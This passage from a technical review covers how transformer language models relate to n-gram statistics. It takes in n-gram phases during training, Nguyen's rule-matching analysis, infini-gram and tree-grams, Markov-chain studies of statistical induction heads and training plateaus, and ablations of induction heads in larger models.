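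For about 78,000 words in ordinary English sentences, they correlated the log-probability that each model gave the word with its n-gram log-probability. In every family of models the correlations peaked in order of n. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models. (These are gradual peaks, unlike the plateaus that appear when transformers train on artificial Markov chains.)

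The n-gram phases are poor evidence for any particular circuit, because models without attention heads also go through them. At each measured step from step 80 onwards, the three architectures' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or more. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next token may produce the phases, regardless of architecture.

The phases come early in training. Michaelov and Levy (2026) found in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that the Pythia models' correlations with bigrams and trigrams peak at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion of 300 billion training tokens. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that Pythia-1B began to predict a name from the context over "the" after about 2,000 steps. The number of tokens does not determine the timing by itself, since the models trained on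 0.5 million tokens per step generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which were trained on 2 million per step.

To see how much of a model's behaviour simple statistics could explain, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log P(word) ≈ β₀ + β₁ × unigram log-probability + β₂ × 5-gram log-probability + β₃ × similarity

Similarity here means how close the word's embedding is to the average embedding of the words before it, with all embeddings taken from a separate, much simpler model. At the point where the unigram term was strongest, the three predictors explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The 98 per cent figure therefore describes models early in training, which have learned little beyond word frequency. The fit then dropped but, excluding the earliest steps, never fell below 50 per cent, even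 for the largest models.

The unigram term also stayed positive through the end of training. Trained models give common words more probability than 5-gram statistics predict, and small models do so more than large ones. Chang and Bergen later found bigram parameters in Pythia checkpoints throughout training, so bigram prediction persists too.

The regression has only four coefficients for tens of thousands of words, and it fitted a separate set of words almost equally well, so little of its fit comes from overfitting. But it predicts only the probability of the word that came next, not how a model divides the remaining probability among other words. It also worked about as well with n-gram counts from a corpus the model had not trained on, so it shows that the models' predictions follow the n-gram statistics of English but does not show whether they depend on the particular counts in their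 training data.

Michaelov and Levy found the same rise and fall in how well models' surprisals fit the time people spend looking at each word as they read. Across Pythia checkpoints, the fit to the time spent on a word at first reading closely tracked the models' similarity to bigrams, with a correlation of 0.993 in one eye-tracking dataset. The pattern also held in GPT-2 and in 22 other models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Any two quantities that rise and fall together during training will correlate strongly, so the correlation is weak evidence about how people read. But the result does suggest that the later departure from n-grams is not just a flaw in how researchers estimate n-gram probabilities, because the reading times do not depend on those estimates.

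### Rules that keep, drop or replace tokens

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Timothy Nguyen, 2024) used a larger set of n-gram rules and looked for a match to each prediction separately. This can show which statistic a model resembles on an individual word, which a correlation over thousands of words cannot.

A rule does one of three things with each recent token. It can keep the token, drop it as though it had never been there, or marginalise it, which means replacing it with a wildcard that any token matches. For the context "a b c", the rule that keeps a and c and marginalises b is:

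R(t | a b c) = C(a ∗ c t) / C(a ∗ c ∗)

The numerator counts the places in the training data where a is followed by any token, then c, then t. The denominator counts the places with the same pattern but any token in place of t. Nguyen modelled the three options loosely on attention, which can use a token, ignore it, or treat it like other tokens with a similar role.

To measure how well a rule matches a transformer, Nguyen used the variational distance between their next-token distributions, p and q:

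d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

Take the small training text from the start of this report, in which cats and dogs sat, saw and ran. Suppose that after "the dog" a transformer gives "sat" a probability of 0.45, the full stop 0.30, "ran" 0.15 and "saw" 0.10. With two tokens of context there are five distinct rules:

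| What the rule does | What it looks up | Its prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both tokens | the dog | sat 0.5, full stop 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Keeps only "dog" | dog | sat 0.5, full stop 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Keeps "the", marginalises "dog" | the ∗ | sat 0.4, saw 0.2, ran 0.2, full stop 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Keeps "the", drops "dog" | the | cat 0.6, dog 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Drops both | nothing | each token's overall frequency | 0.56 |

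The wildcard rule is closest to the transformer's prediction. It uses what cats did to predict what a dog will do, which an ordinary n-gram model cannot, though it does so crudely, by letting any word stand in for "dog". It also agrees with the transformer that "sat" is the most likely token. The rule that keeps both tokens ties "sat" with the full stop, which Nguyen would score as half an agreement.

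Nguyen's main model had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen also used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia as a check on harder text. The rules used up to seven tokens of context, with counts taken from each model's training data.

The models' fit to n-gram rules changed during training in line with the phases found in other studies. The distance between their predictions and the best rule fell and later rose again for rules using up to four tokens of context, but for six and seven tokens it was still falling at the end. When Nguyen overfitted a 1.4-billion-parameter model by training it on TinyStories for too long, its loss on the training text kept falling, but it got worse at predicting that same text from only the last two to seven tokens. It had apparently memorised long passages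 at the expense of short-range statistics.

### Which predictions a rule can match

On average, n-gram rules work best for contexts that are common in the training data, but frequency is an unreliable guide to how well they work for a given context. Nguyen sampled about 6,000 seven-token contexts from TinyStories and compared the predictions of five models that differed only in the order of their training data. Even for contexts that occurred only once, some predictions were close to the 8-gram counts, while others had almost nothing in common with them.

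Agreement between the five models was more informative. Where their predictions varied little, a single ordinary n-gram rule of some length usually came close to all five. This held for rare contexts too, where the best rule often used only the last few tokens. When the five predictions are far from one another, no single rule can be close to all of them.

Nguyen found the same pattern in six-token contexts from Wikipedia. The pattern is useful because it helps predict whether a rule will fit, though not which one. Nguyen tested at most eight rules on these contexts, so a chance match was unlikely.

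In a related experiment on bigrams alone, Nguyen gave single tokens to two transformers and compared their predictions with the bigram table. The transformer that could see only one token at a time during training matched the table much more closely than the one trained normally. In normal training, a token almost always has others before it, so the model is rarely trained to predict from one token alone. Both models did badly on rare tokens.

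### How often the best rule agrees

For each token in 100 unseen stories and ten unseen stretches of Wikipedia, Nguyen found the rule closest to the transformer's prediction and checked whether both had the same likeliest token. The columns give the maximum number of context tokens, and the figures are percentages:

| Text and rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories: all rules | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
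| TinyStories: keep or drop | 30.0 | 44.5 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 71.1 |
| TinyStories: ordinary n-grams | 30.0 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| TinyStories: fixed back-off | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Wikipedia: all rules | 24.3 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| Wikipedia: keep or drop | 24.3 | 39.0 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Wikipedia: ordinary n-grams | 24.3 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 52.8 |
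| Wikipedia: fixed back-off | 24.3 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.9 |

Nguyen's main figures, 79 per cent for TinyStories and 68 per cent for Wikipedia, use a different distance to choose the rule: the largest gap in probability for any single token. That distance depends mainly on the most likely tokens, so choosing the rule this way gives slightly higher scores on this test.

The match extends to some of the transformer's mistakes. In one story the text reads "Roxy loved to climb", but the transformer predicted "play" after "loved to". The closest rule also predicted "play", based on what follows the sequence of a full stop, any one token, and "loved to".

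With only one token of context, as in a bigram, the best available rule picks the transformer's top-ranked token 30 per cent of the time in children's stories and 24 per cent in Wikipedia. When Nguyen trained three sizes of model for one pass through Wikipedia, the one-token share fell from 25.9 per cent at 160 million parameters to 24.3 per cent at 1.4 billion, while the share with seven tokens of context rose from 63.8 to 65.0 per cent.

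Predictions that agree on the top token can still differ considerably in the probabilities they give other tokens. With all rules and seven tokens, the average variational distance was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, even the best-fitting rule therefore misplaced more than a third of the probability on average.

### Choosing a rule after seeing the answer

Nguyen picks the closest rule separately for each token, after seeing the transformer's prediction. With seven tokens of context, there are eight ordinary n-gram rules, 128 rules that keep or drop tokens, and several hundred with wildcards. Each set contains the previous one, so adding rules can reduce the distance to the best one but never increase it, whether or not the new rules resemble anything the transformer does.

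The back-off rows in the table show roughly how much choosing the rule afterwards matters. Back-off sets the rule in advance by always using the longest context that has a count, and its agreement is 57 per cent on TinyStories and 44 per cent on Wikipedia. The ordinary n-gram rows use the same counts but pick the context length afterwards, which adds 8.9 percentage points on both datasets. Dropping and marginalising tokens adds about another 12 points.

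Nguyen considered whether a large enough set of rules would fit any prediction. In the extreme case, the set would have one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of 1. One of these rules would always agree with the transformer's top choice, but its distance would be large whenever the transformer gave substantial probability to two or more tokens. In Nguyen's results the distances shrink along with the disagreements, which rules out the extreme case but not milder ones, because a larger set would reduce the distance somewhat anyway. A useful baseline would be how well the best of the several hundred rules fits a prediction that the transformer made for a different context, but the published comparisons do not include one.

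Some of the gain from choosing the rule after seeing the prediction may well be real, because attention lets a transformer use different tokens in different contexts, which a single fixed rule cannot imitate. But nobody has written down how the choice would work. Nguyen acknowledges this, calling the account descriptive, not explanatory. It finds a rule that matches a prediction already made, but doesn't say beforehand which rule will match or why.

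Different mechanisms could produce this match, as with any match between outputs. The transformer that predicted "play" for Roxy may have stored what usually follows "loved to", or it may have learned that children in these stories like to play. Michaelov and colleagues' regression reduces the problem of choice by using one set of coefficients for every word, but it is no better for distinguishing these two cases.

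### One rule for every context

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of a rule fixed in advance. It describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that can count a string of any length in a fraction of a second. The paper's "∞-gram" model finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the context that also occurs in the corpus, and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. Unlike Nguyen's rules, the model has no upper limit on the length of the run.

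Using an index of 360 billion tokens, they tested it on human-written text that they had taken care to exclude from the index. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, the figure exceeded 75 per cent. These percentages measure success at predicting people's writing, so they are not comparable with Nguyen's, which measure agreement with a transformer.

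What they do show about transformers comes from the differences between the two. On tokens to which Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, gave very little probability, the ∞-gram model was still right more than 20 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues then mixed its predictions with those of neural models and reduced perplexity by up to 73 per cent, with gains even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A model that already carried out the same lookup would have had little to gain. (Part of the improvement may come from text in the index that Llama 2 had never read.)

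Long exact matches are a poor guide to what transformers predict. On Wikipedia, Nguyen's back-off rule stopped improving after four tokens. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, for predicting the text itself, a version of infini-gram with a limited context improved up to 4-grams on TinyStories and then got worse. At n = 8, 60 per cent of the n-grams in the data occur only once, so a table of counts has almost nothing to average.

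Das and colleagues proposed the tree-gram, a different kind of n-gram model that uses only the last n−1 tokens. It turns each token into a vector and combines neighbouring vectors step by step in a tree to make a prediction, rather than looking up the whole string. Similar strings get similar vectors, so the model can make reasonable predictions for strings that weren't in its training data.

Several deep neural networks, including the transformers GPT-2 and Llama as well as Mamba, reached nearly the same loss as one another when limited to the same number of tokens as tree-grams. The researchers took this loss as an estimate of the best that any predictor could do with that much context. Tree-grams matched it up to about n = 8, while older count-based models matched it only for small n.

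A transformer with eight tokens of context can differ from a table of counts because it estimates the same n-gram probabilities better than counting does. Such a difference counts as a poor fit under Nguyen's distance measure, and Nguyen's rules left out smoothed n-gram models, which would have reduced some of the mismatch. A tree-gram, however, is a neural network with a short window. It has embeddings, feed-forward layers and about a thousand dimensions, so it gives researchers no simple table to look for inside a transformer. Models with equal loss can also make different predictions, and Das and colleagues did not compare the tree-gram's predictions with the transformer's token by token.

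Beyond n = 8, the deep networks predicted better than the tree-grams, and they still did at n = 32, the longest context tested. Some of that advantage may come from training, since the networks were trained on about six times as many tokens and the methods for training tree-grams are new. But the networks' loss was also lower at 32 tokens than at 8, so even in simple children's stories they were using words too far back for any of Nguyen's rules to cover.

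## Markov-chain experiments: from copying to counting, 2024 to 2025

If an induction head attends equally to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, its output reflects how often each successor occurred. The head then does more than copy and acts as an in-context bigram model. Natural text is a poor test of whether heads do this, because the true next-token probabilities are unknown and the model's weights also store corpus statistics that affect its predictions. In 2024, several research groups avoided both problems by training small transformers on random Markov chains.

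A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. If each state is a token, the chain is a bigram model that generates text. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each 100-token training sequence from a new chain, usually with two or three states, and trained transformers to predict each next token. For each state, they chose the probabilities of the next state uniformly at random from all the sets that add up to 1. Every transition is equally likely when averaged over many chains, so storing bigram statistics from the training data would not help the model, and it has to estimate each chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

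This set-up also determines the best possible prediction. If state i has had N_i successors so far, of which c_ij were state j, and there are k states, the best estimate is:

P(j | i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

This is add-one smoothing. It is Bayes-optimal here because every table of probabilities was equally likely at the start. That means it has the lowest average loss of any predictor given how the researchers drew the chains but not which chain produced the sequence.

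### A head that counts

Suppose the states are a, b and c, and a model has read ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | c | a | b | a | c | c | b | a |
| Token before it | – | b | a | c | a | b | a | c | c | b |
| Attention from position 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A previous-token head in the first layer fills in the third row. The current token is "a", so the head in the second layer attends to the positions that have "a" in that row, which are 3, 5 and 7. All three match equally well, so softmax gives each a third of the attention. The tokens there are c, b and c. If the head copies what it attends to, its output is the average of the three, which is 2/3 for "c" and 1/3 for "b". Those are the bigram frequencies, and the head computes them by averaging over the matches, without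 keeping a running count.

The possible strategies give clearly different predictions for this sequence:

| Strategy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unigram counts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bigram counts | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Edelman and colleagues call this mechanism a statistical induction head. They trained transformers with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward layers. The trained models came close to the Bayes-optimal loss, and their attention matched the pattern in the example. The researchers did not ablate the heads, but in a model this small, earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through these two heads, so the attention patterns are better evidence than they would be in a large model.

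The results provide less evidence about whether the model adds the 1 to each count. Edelman and colleagues measured predictions at the end of each sequence, where a three-state chain has visited each state about 33 times on average. If 20 of 33 transitions went to "b", the raw frequency is 0.61 and the smoothed one is 0.58, so a model that ignored smoothing would predict almost as well.

### Unigrams first

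During training, the loss dropped quickly, stayed almost level for a long time and then dropped again. To see which strategy the models were using at each stage, Edelman and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models' predictions and those of each strategy. The predictions started out uniform, followed the unigram frequencies of the current sequence throughout the plateau, and switched to bigram frequencies at the second drop. The previous-token and matching patterns appeared in the attention heads at the same time as this switch. Ten runs with different random starting points went through the same stages, though not at exactly the same times. One-layer models stayed at the unigram level even after eight times as much training.

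Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram stage helps or hinders learning the bigram solution. They used four-state chains in which all states are equally common in the long run, so counting single tokens is no better than guessing. Transformers trained only on these chains skipped the unigram plateau, still formed induction heads, and also did well on ordinary chains.

The researchers then added chains whose next token does not depend on the current one, for which unigram counts are the best strategy. These chains made up a quarter of the mixture. The models still saw all the original sequences, yet they took longer to form induction heads, though they ended with a slightly lower loss. So data that reward the simpler strategy can delay the better one. This is weaker evidence that the unigram stage causes the delay on ordinary chains, since the extra sequences also change the updates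 that the other sequences produce.

A simplified model suggests why the delay happens. One matrix determines which tokens match, and a set of numbers, one for each distance, determines how far back the first layer looks. For two-state chains, Edelman and colleagues calculated how the first two training steps change both. The first step pushes the matrix towards matching each token with itself, but it pushes the first layer mainly towards looking at distance zero, the current token. If the matrix has barely changed by then, the model is only counting tokens. Distance one, the previous token, gets the largest push only in the second step, once the matrix has begun to match tokens. Bietti and colleagues had found the same dependence in their trigger task, where the previous-token head also learned last.

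The calculation also predicted something odd. On the way to a previous-token head, the first layer should learn to look back one, three and five tokens, but not two or four. Consider a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability a, and let λ = 2a − 1. If a head finds tokens that came m steps after a copy of the current one, the value of those tokens for predicting the next one is proportional to λ^(m+1). For a chain that stays put 80 per cent of the time, λ is 0.6, and for one that stays put 20 per cent of the time it is −0.6:

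| Distance m | λ = 0.6 | λ = −0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Looking back two tokens helps with one chain and hurts by the same amount with the other. This alternating pattern appeared in real two-layer transformers shortly before the second drop in loss, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of how the circuit forms. The simplified model explains the plateau less well, because it spent little or no time at the unigram stage.

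### Longer contexts

A trigram version of the task draws a separate set of next-token probabilities for every pair of tokens. The ten-token example ends in "b a". That pair also appears at positions 1–2 and 5–6, followed by "c" both times. Trigram counting therefore gives "c" a probability of 1, while the Bayes-optimal estimate is 3/5.

To match pairs, the second layer needs to know the last two tokens before each position. The simplest solution is to have one first-layer head look back one token and another look back two. Each token that matches then adds to the attention score, and with large enough scores nearly all the attention goes to complete matches. (D'Angelo and colleagues later studied what partial matches contribute.)

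Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads in each layer on trigram sequences of 200 tokens. The models began with uniform predictions, then learned unigrams, bigrams and finally trigrams, with plateaus between stages. Models with only one head in each layer did no better than bigram prediction. Models with n−1 heads in the first layer learned n-grams, and their heads specialised by distance, as expected.

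N-gram counting is the right answer in these tasks, so finding it there is less informative than finding it where another method would work better. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used sequences generated by random finite automata, which are machines with a few hidden states that emit a symbol each time they change state. Each automaton had between 4 and 12 main states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. A model read 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, predicting each symbol as it went, then faced a different automaton in the next example. The hidden state can depend on symbols from far back, so no short n-gram model gives the correct predictions.

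Akyürek and colleagues examined a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which together gave each position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5, which they call an n-gram head, attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. It did not seem to pick out positions where the automaton had been in the same hidden state, which it should have done if the model were inferring the automaton.

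They also compared predictions over the first 100 symbols of each test sequence, using total variation distance:

| Compared with | Distance from a 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|
| Neural network given only in-context n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| Trigram model with back-off | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that infers an automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The network in the top row received the unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies of the text so far and learned how to combine them. It came closest to the transformer, which suggests that the transformer also weighs contexts of different lengths. A transformer with only two layers was closer to a bigram model (0.20) than to a trigram model (0.25).

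Early in a sequence there is too little text to identify the automaton, which favours simple counting. Over the full test sequences, a transformer's predictions were only 0.20 from the true probabilities, so the n-gram description may fit later predictions less well. Small neural networks trained to read the models' internal vectors recovered bigram and trigram frequencies better from transformers than from other architectures, but they also detected better from transformers whether two positions shared a hidden state. The transformer therefore had information about the automaton as well, and nobody removed the n-gram heads to see how much it relied on them.

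Akyürek and colleagues tested the reverse by building n-gram heads into models that lack ordinary attention. Each head gives equal attention to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last one, two or three tokens, and training adjusts only what the head outputs. In RetNet, a network that carries information forward in a running state, a one-token head cut the distance between predicted and true probabilities from 0.39 to 0.31. Adding a two-token head cut it to 0.23, and adding a three-token head made little further difference. In GLA, another such network, all three heads together cut the distance from 0.62 to 0.21, almost exactly what the transformer achieved with the same training data. In-context n-gram counts are therefore enough to close most of the gap between these architectures on this task, whether or not the transformer gets its advantage that way.

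### How many layers and heads it takes

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues found in *Transformers on Markov data* that trained transformers don't need a separate head for each additional token of context. They used chains of order k, in which the next token depends on the last k tokens, so a bigram model has order 1 and a trigram model has order 2. On sequences of two symbols, transformers with two layers and one head per layer learned chains of order 4, and those with three layers learned order 8.

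This seems to contradict the finding by Edelman and colleagues that single-head models could not get past bigrams. But those models had attention layers only. Rajaraman and colleagues used standard transformers, with feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector, and stress that they trained them for long enough. They then looked for circuits that could explain the difference, and proved that three designs can compute in-context frequencies for any order k:

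| Type of transformer | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2 | k in the first layer |
| Attention only | about log₂ k | 1 |
| With layer normalisation | 3 | 1 |

The design with about log₂ k layers works by doubling. One head combines each token with the one before it, so every position has a record of two tokens. A head in the next layer combines that record with the one two positions back, which makes four tokens, and the layer after that makes eight. The last layer matches the records. (The theorem puts the total at log₂(k + 1), rounded up. This appears to omit the matching layer, since it would allow a one-layer model for k = 1.)

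The three-layer design packs the whole context into one vector by weighting each token according to its distance. The most recent token counts 1, the one before it 3, the next 9, and so on. For k = 3, the context "a b a" becomes 10 for "a" and 3 for "b", and no other context of three tokens gives the same totals. One layer computes this vector for the last k tokens up to each position, another computes it for the k tokens before that position, and the final layer compares them.

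Attention compares vectors by their dot product, which can favour the wrong context. The dot product of (10, 3) with itself is 109, but with (13, 0), the vector for "a a a", it is 130. Layer normalisation fixes this by scaling every vector to length 1, so the exact match scores 1 and "a a a" scores 0.96. Different contexts never point in the same direction, because the entries of each vector add up to the same number, here 13.

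The guaranteed difference between two contexts shrinks by a factor of three with each added token, so the head needs ever larger attention scores to separate them. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that the number of bits per parameter has to grow in proportion to k. The same number of layers and heads is therefore enough for any order only if precision can increase, which it can't in a real model that stores its weights in 16 bits.

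### What a construction leaves open

None of this shows that the trained models use these circuits. Rajaraman and colleagues measured a low loss and proved that suitable weights exist, but they did not find weights of 1, 3 and 9 in a trained model. With only two symbols, there may be easier ways to summarise a context. Svete and Cotterell's theorem is less closely related to the Markov-chain experiments, because it concerns n-gram models with fixed probabilities, which a transformer would have to store in its weights. The constructions of Rajaraman and colleagues instead compute the probabilities from the sequence.

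We learn more about trained models from impossibility proofs, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer, even with feed-forward layers, must grow almost in proportion to the sequence length to compute such frequencies. This extends Sanford and colleagues' result from copying to counting.

They also proved that a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer cannot match contexts of four or more tokens exactly. The proof assumes that first-layer attention depends only on position, not on the tokens. This held closely in a model they trained on chains of order 1, but in models trained on order 3, the attention of some heads varied with the input. The theorem also does not rule out good performance, since a trained model could predict well without matching contexts exactly.

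### Why training stalls

Existence proofs also cannot explain the plateaus. To explain them, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, examined what happens to the training signal once a model has learned to count n-grams shorter than the task requires.

Suppose in one sequence, "c" follows "a b" 90 per cent of the time and "c b" 10 per cent of the time, and the two contexts are equally common. A bigram model uses only "b", so it gives "c" a probability of 0.5 in both. As in the zero-layer model, the push on the score of "c" is the true probability minus the predicted one, which is +0.4 after "a b" and −0.4 after "c b". These cancel, so no small change that treats both contexts alike lowers the loss.

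The model would improve if it could tell the two contexts apart. This requires one head to fetch the token two positions back and the next layer to use that token in matching. Neither change reduces the loss until the other has begun, so training initially provides no gradient toward either.

Varre and colleagues proved this for n-grams of any length in a simplified two-layer transformer. The gradient at the weights that implement a shorter n-gram model approaches zero as sequences get longer and attention gets sharper. They call these weights near-stationary points because the gradient is not exactly zero in a real model. Counts from a finite sequence differ a little from the true probabilities, and softmax always leaves some attention on positions that don't match.

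The experiment used trigram sequences of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of five symbols. The model had two heads in its first layer. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. During the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token, so the model was a bigram model with a redundant head. One head then shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped again.

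The theorem is consistent with this sequence of plateaus but does not predict it. Under certain assumptions, a model that matches only the token two positions back is also near-stationary. In these random chains that token is as informative as the previous one, so the theorem does not explain why training should find the previous token first. It also does not determine how long a plateau lasts or how the model leaves it. Varre and colleagues mention the curvature of the loss and the randomness of training as possibilities. The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely long sequences, but the experiment used sequences of 32 tokens, in which each of the 25 possible pairs of its five symbols occurs only about once. The researchers say it is unclear which estimate transformers learn at such lengths, even at the end of training.

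### From a fixed rule to an induction head

These plateaus all separate one kind of in-context counting from another. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, studied the move from a fixed rule that is the same for every sequence to an induction head. In one part of their task, the answer was always the token two positions before the current one. They call this a 4-gram rule because it fits within a three-token context window, although it uses only one of those tokens. In the other part, the answer was what an induction head would produce.

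They proved that training goes through four phases. The model learns nearly all of the fixed rule while at least 99 per cent of the induction loss remains. A plateau follows, then induction appears quickly, and finally both parts converge. The length of the plateau is proportional to:

(1 + α)² × L × log(1/σ) / w²

α is the weight of the fixed rule relative to induction, L is the length of the sequence, σ is the size of the weights at the start, and w measures how sharply the ideal induction head matches tokens. Doubling the length of the sequences doubles the plateau. So does starting with weights of 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

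The delay has two causes. First, the induction part contributes much less to the loss in long sequences, so its training signal is weaker. Second, the fixed rule depends on position, which one parameter controls directly, whereas token matching depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. When both weights are tiny, changing either has almost no effect, and each grows at a rate proportional to its current size.

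This kind of growth looks sudden because nearly all of the visible improvement comes at the end, even though the weights change smoothly. In one example, the two weights start at 0.01 and end at 0.49. If they grew at a constant percentage rate, they would be at 0.07 halfway through. Their product, which determines how strongly tokens match, would then be only 2 per cent of its final value.

The proof needed strong simplifications. The inputs are random real numbers rather than tokens, and the model has six trainable parameters. The first layer is also trained to completion before the second one starts, so a perfect previous-token head already exists when the plateau begins. Edelman and colleagues, by contrast, attribute a large part of the delay to waiting for that head to form. Both mechanisms could operate in an ordinary transformer, but neither study measures how much each contributes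 there.

### From three symbols to 50,000 tokens

In a 100-token sequence with three states, each of the nine possible pairs occurs about 11 times on average, whereas most of the distinct words on a page of English occur only once or twice. For those words, a head that counts successors and a head that copies the latest one make nearly the same prediction, so the difference matters mainly for common words and for long or repetitive texts. Edelman and colleagues saw the same training stages with more than three states, but they had to lengthen the sequences to 200 tokens before the unigram stage was clearly visible.

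The chains also have no equivalent of similar words. Knowing what follows "a" doesn't help predict what follows "b", because the researchers drew the two sets of probabilities independently. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* distinguishes n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities for each context from those that calculate the probabilities from a representation of the context. Natural language is closer to the second kind, and the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues found in a large model would be useless on random chains.

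In language models, the unigram and bigram stages of training involve corpus statistics, while in the Markov-chain experiments they involve counts from the current sequence. A language model could learn corpus bigrams early and in-context bigrams much later, so the similar order of the stages is not evidence that the same process causes both.

The most direct test on natural text came from Akyürek and colleagues, who put their built-in n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters. They replaced two layers of each model with heads that match one, two and three tokens, keeping the number of parameters about the same, and trained on 7 billion tokens. Perplexity fell in all three architectures:

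| Model | Ordinary version | With n-gram heads |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 |
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 |

When the heads in GLA were limited to matching a single token, as a basic induction head does, perplexity fell only to 15.54. Longer matches are therefore useful in ordinary text as well as artificial sequences. The transformer improved most, even though its own attention heads could in principle have learned to do the same. It had evidently not learned to use in-context n-grams as well as it could have at this size and with this much training.

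## What ablations show about induction heads in larger language models, 2024 to 2026

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but they removed heads only from small models. From 2024, other researchers ran such ablations on pretrained models with billions of parameters. Their results support the narrower claim that induction heads matter a great deal for copying from context but seem to matter less for inferring a task from a few examples. In their review of November 2026, Barez and colleagues also link the ablation evidence to the small attention-only model, and describe induction in larger models as more complex, with the heads forming part of circuits spread over many components.

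The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" shows why copying text and learning a task from examples can be separate abilities. The current token is a colon, so an in-context bigram model finds the two earlier colons and gives "Athens" and "Beijing" a probability of 0.5 each. The right answer, "Cairo", has a count of zero. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, call tasks like this abstractive. They call tasks whose answer is already in the prompt extractive, and literal copying can solve only that kind.

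### Scoring and removing heads

To find induction heads in large models, researchers still use repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again:

induction score = (1/50) Σ_i a(second copy of token i → first copy of token i+1)

Here *a* is the head's attention weight. A head that always attends to the token after the earlier copy scores close to 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that about 3 per cent of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more on a similar test, and some reached 0.98. The score measures where a head attends, but not what it outputs.

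The result depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which later layers may never have received in training, so some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input. Mean ablation avoids most of this problem by substituting an average output. A pattern knockout is more selective because it blocks attention only to the positions that induction would pick out, and the head can still attend to other positions.

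All these methods can understate what a head does. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct token, and when it is removed, a later head adds 1.5 more than usual. The logit falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the first head's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of compensation between attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens by comparing each head's direct contribution with the change in the logit after its removal. Many heads in the later layers had their effect partly restored.

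Removing more heads at once also removes some of the backups, but it makes the result harder to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found that removing five induction heads had little effect in some models, and it also tested removing whole groups of heads that exchange information. In Pythia-2.8B, the group containing the induction heads had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing a comparison set, half of it from outside the group, eliminated 90.5 per cent of the benefit, so a loss that large is poor evidence of anything specific to induction.

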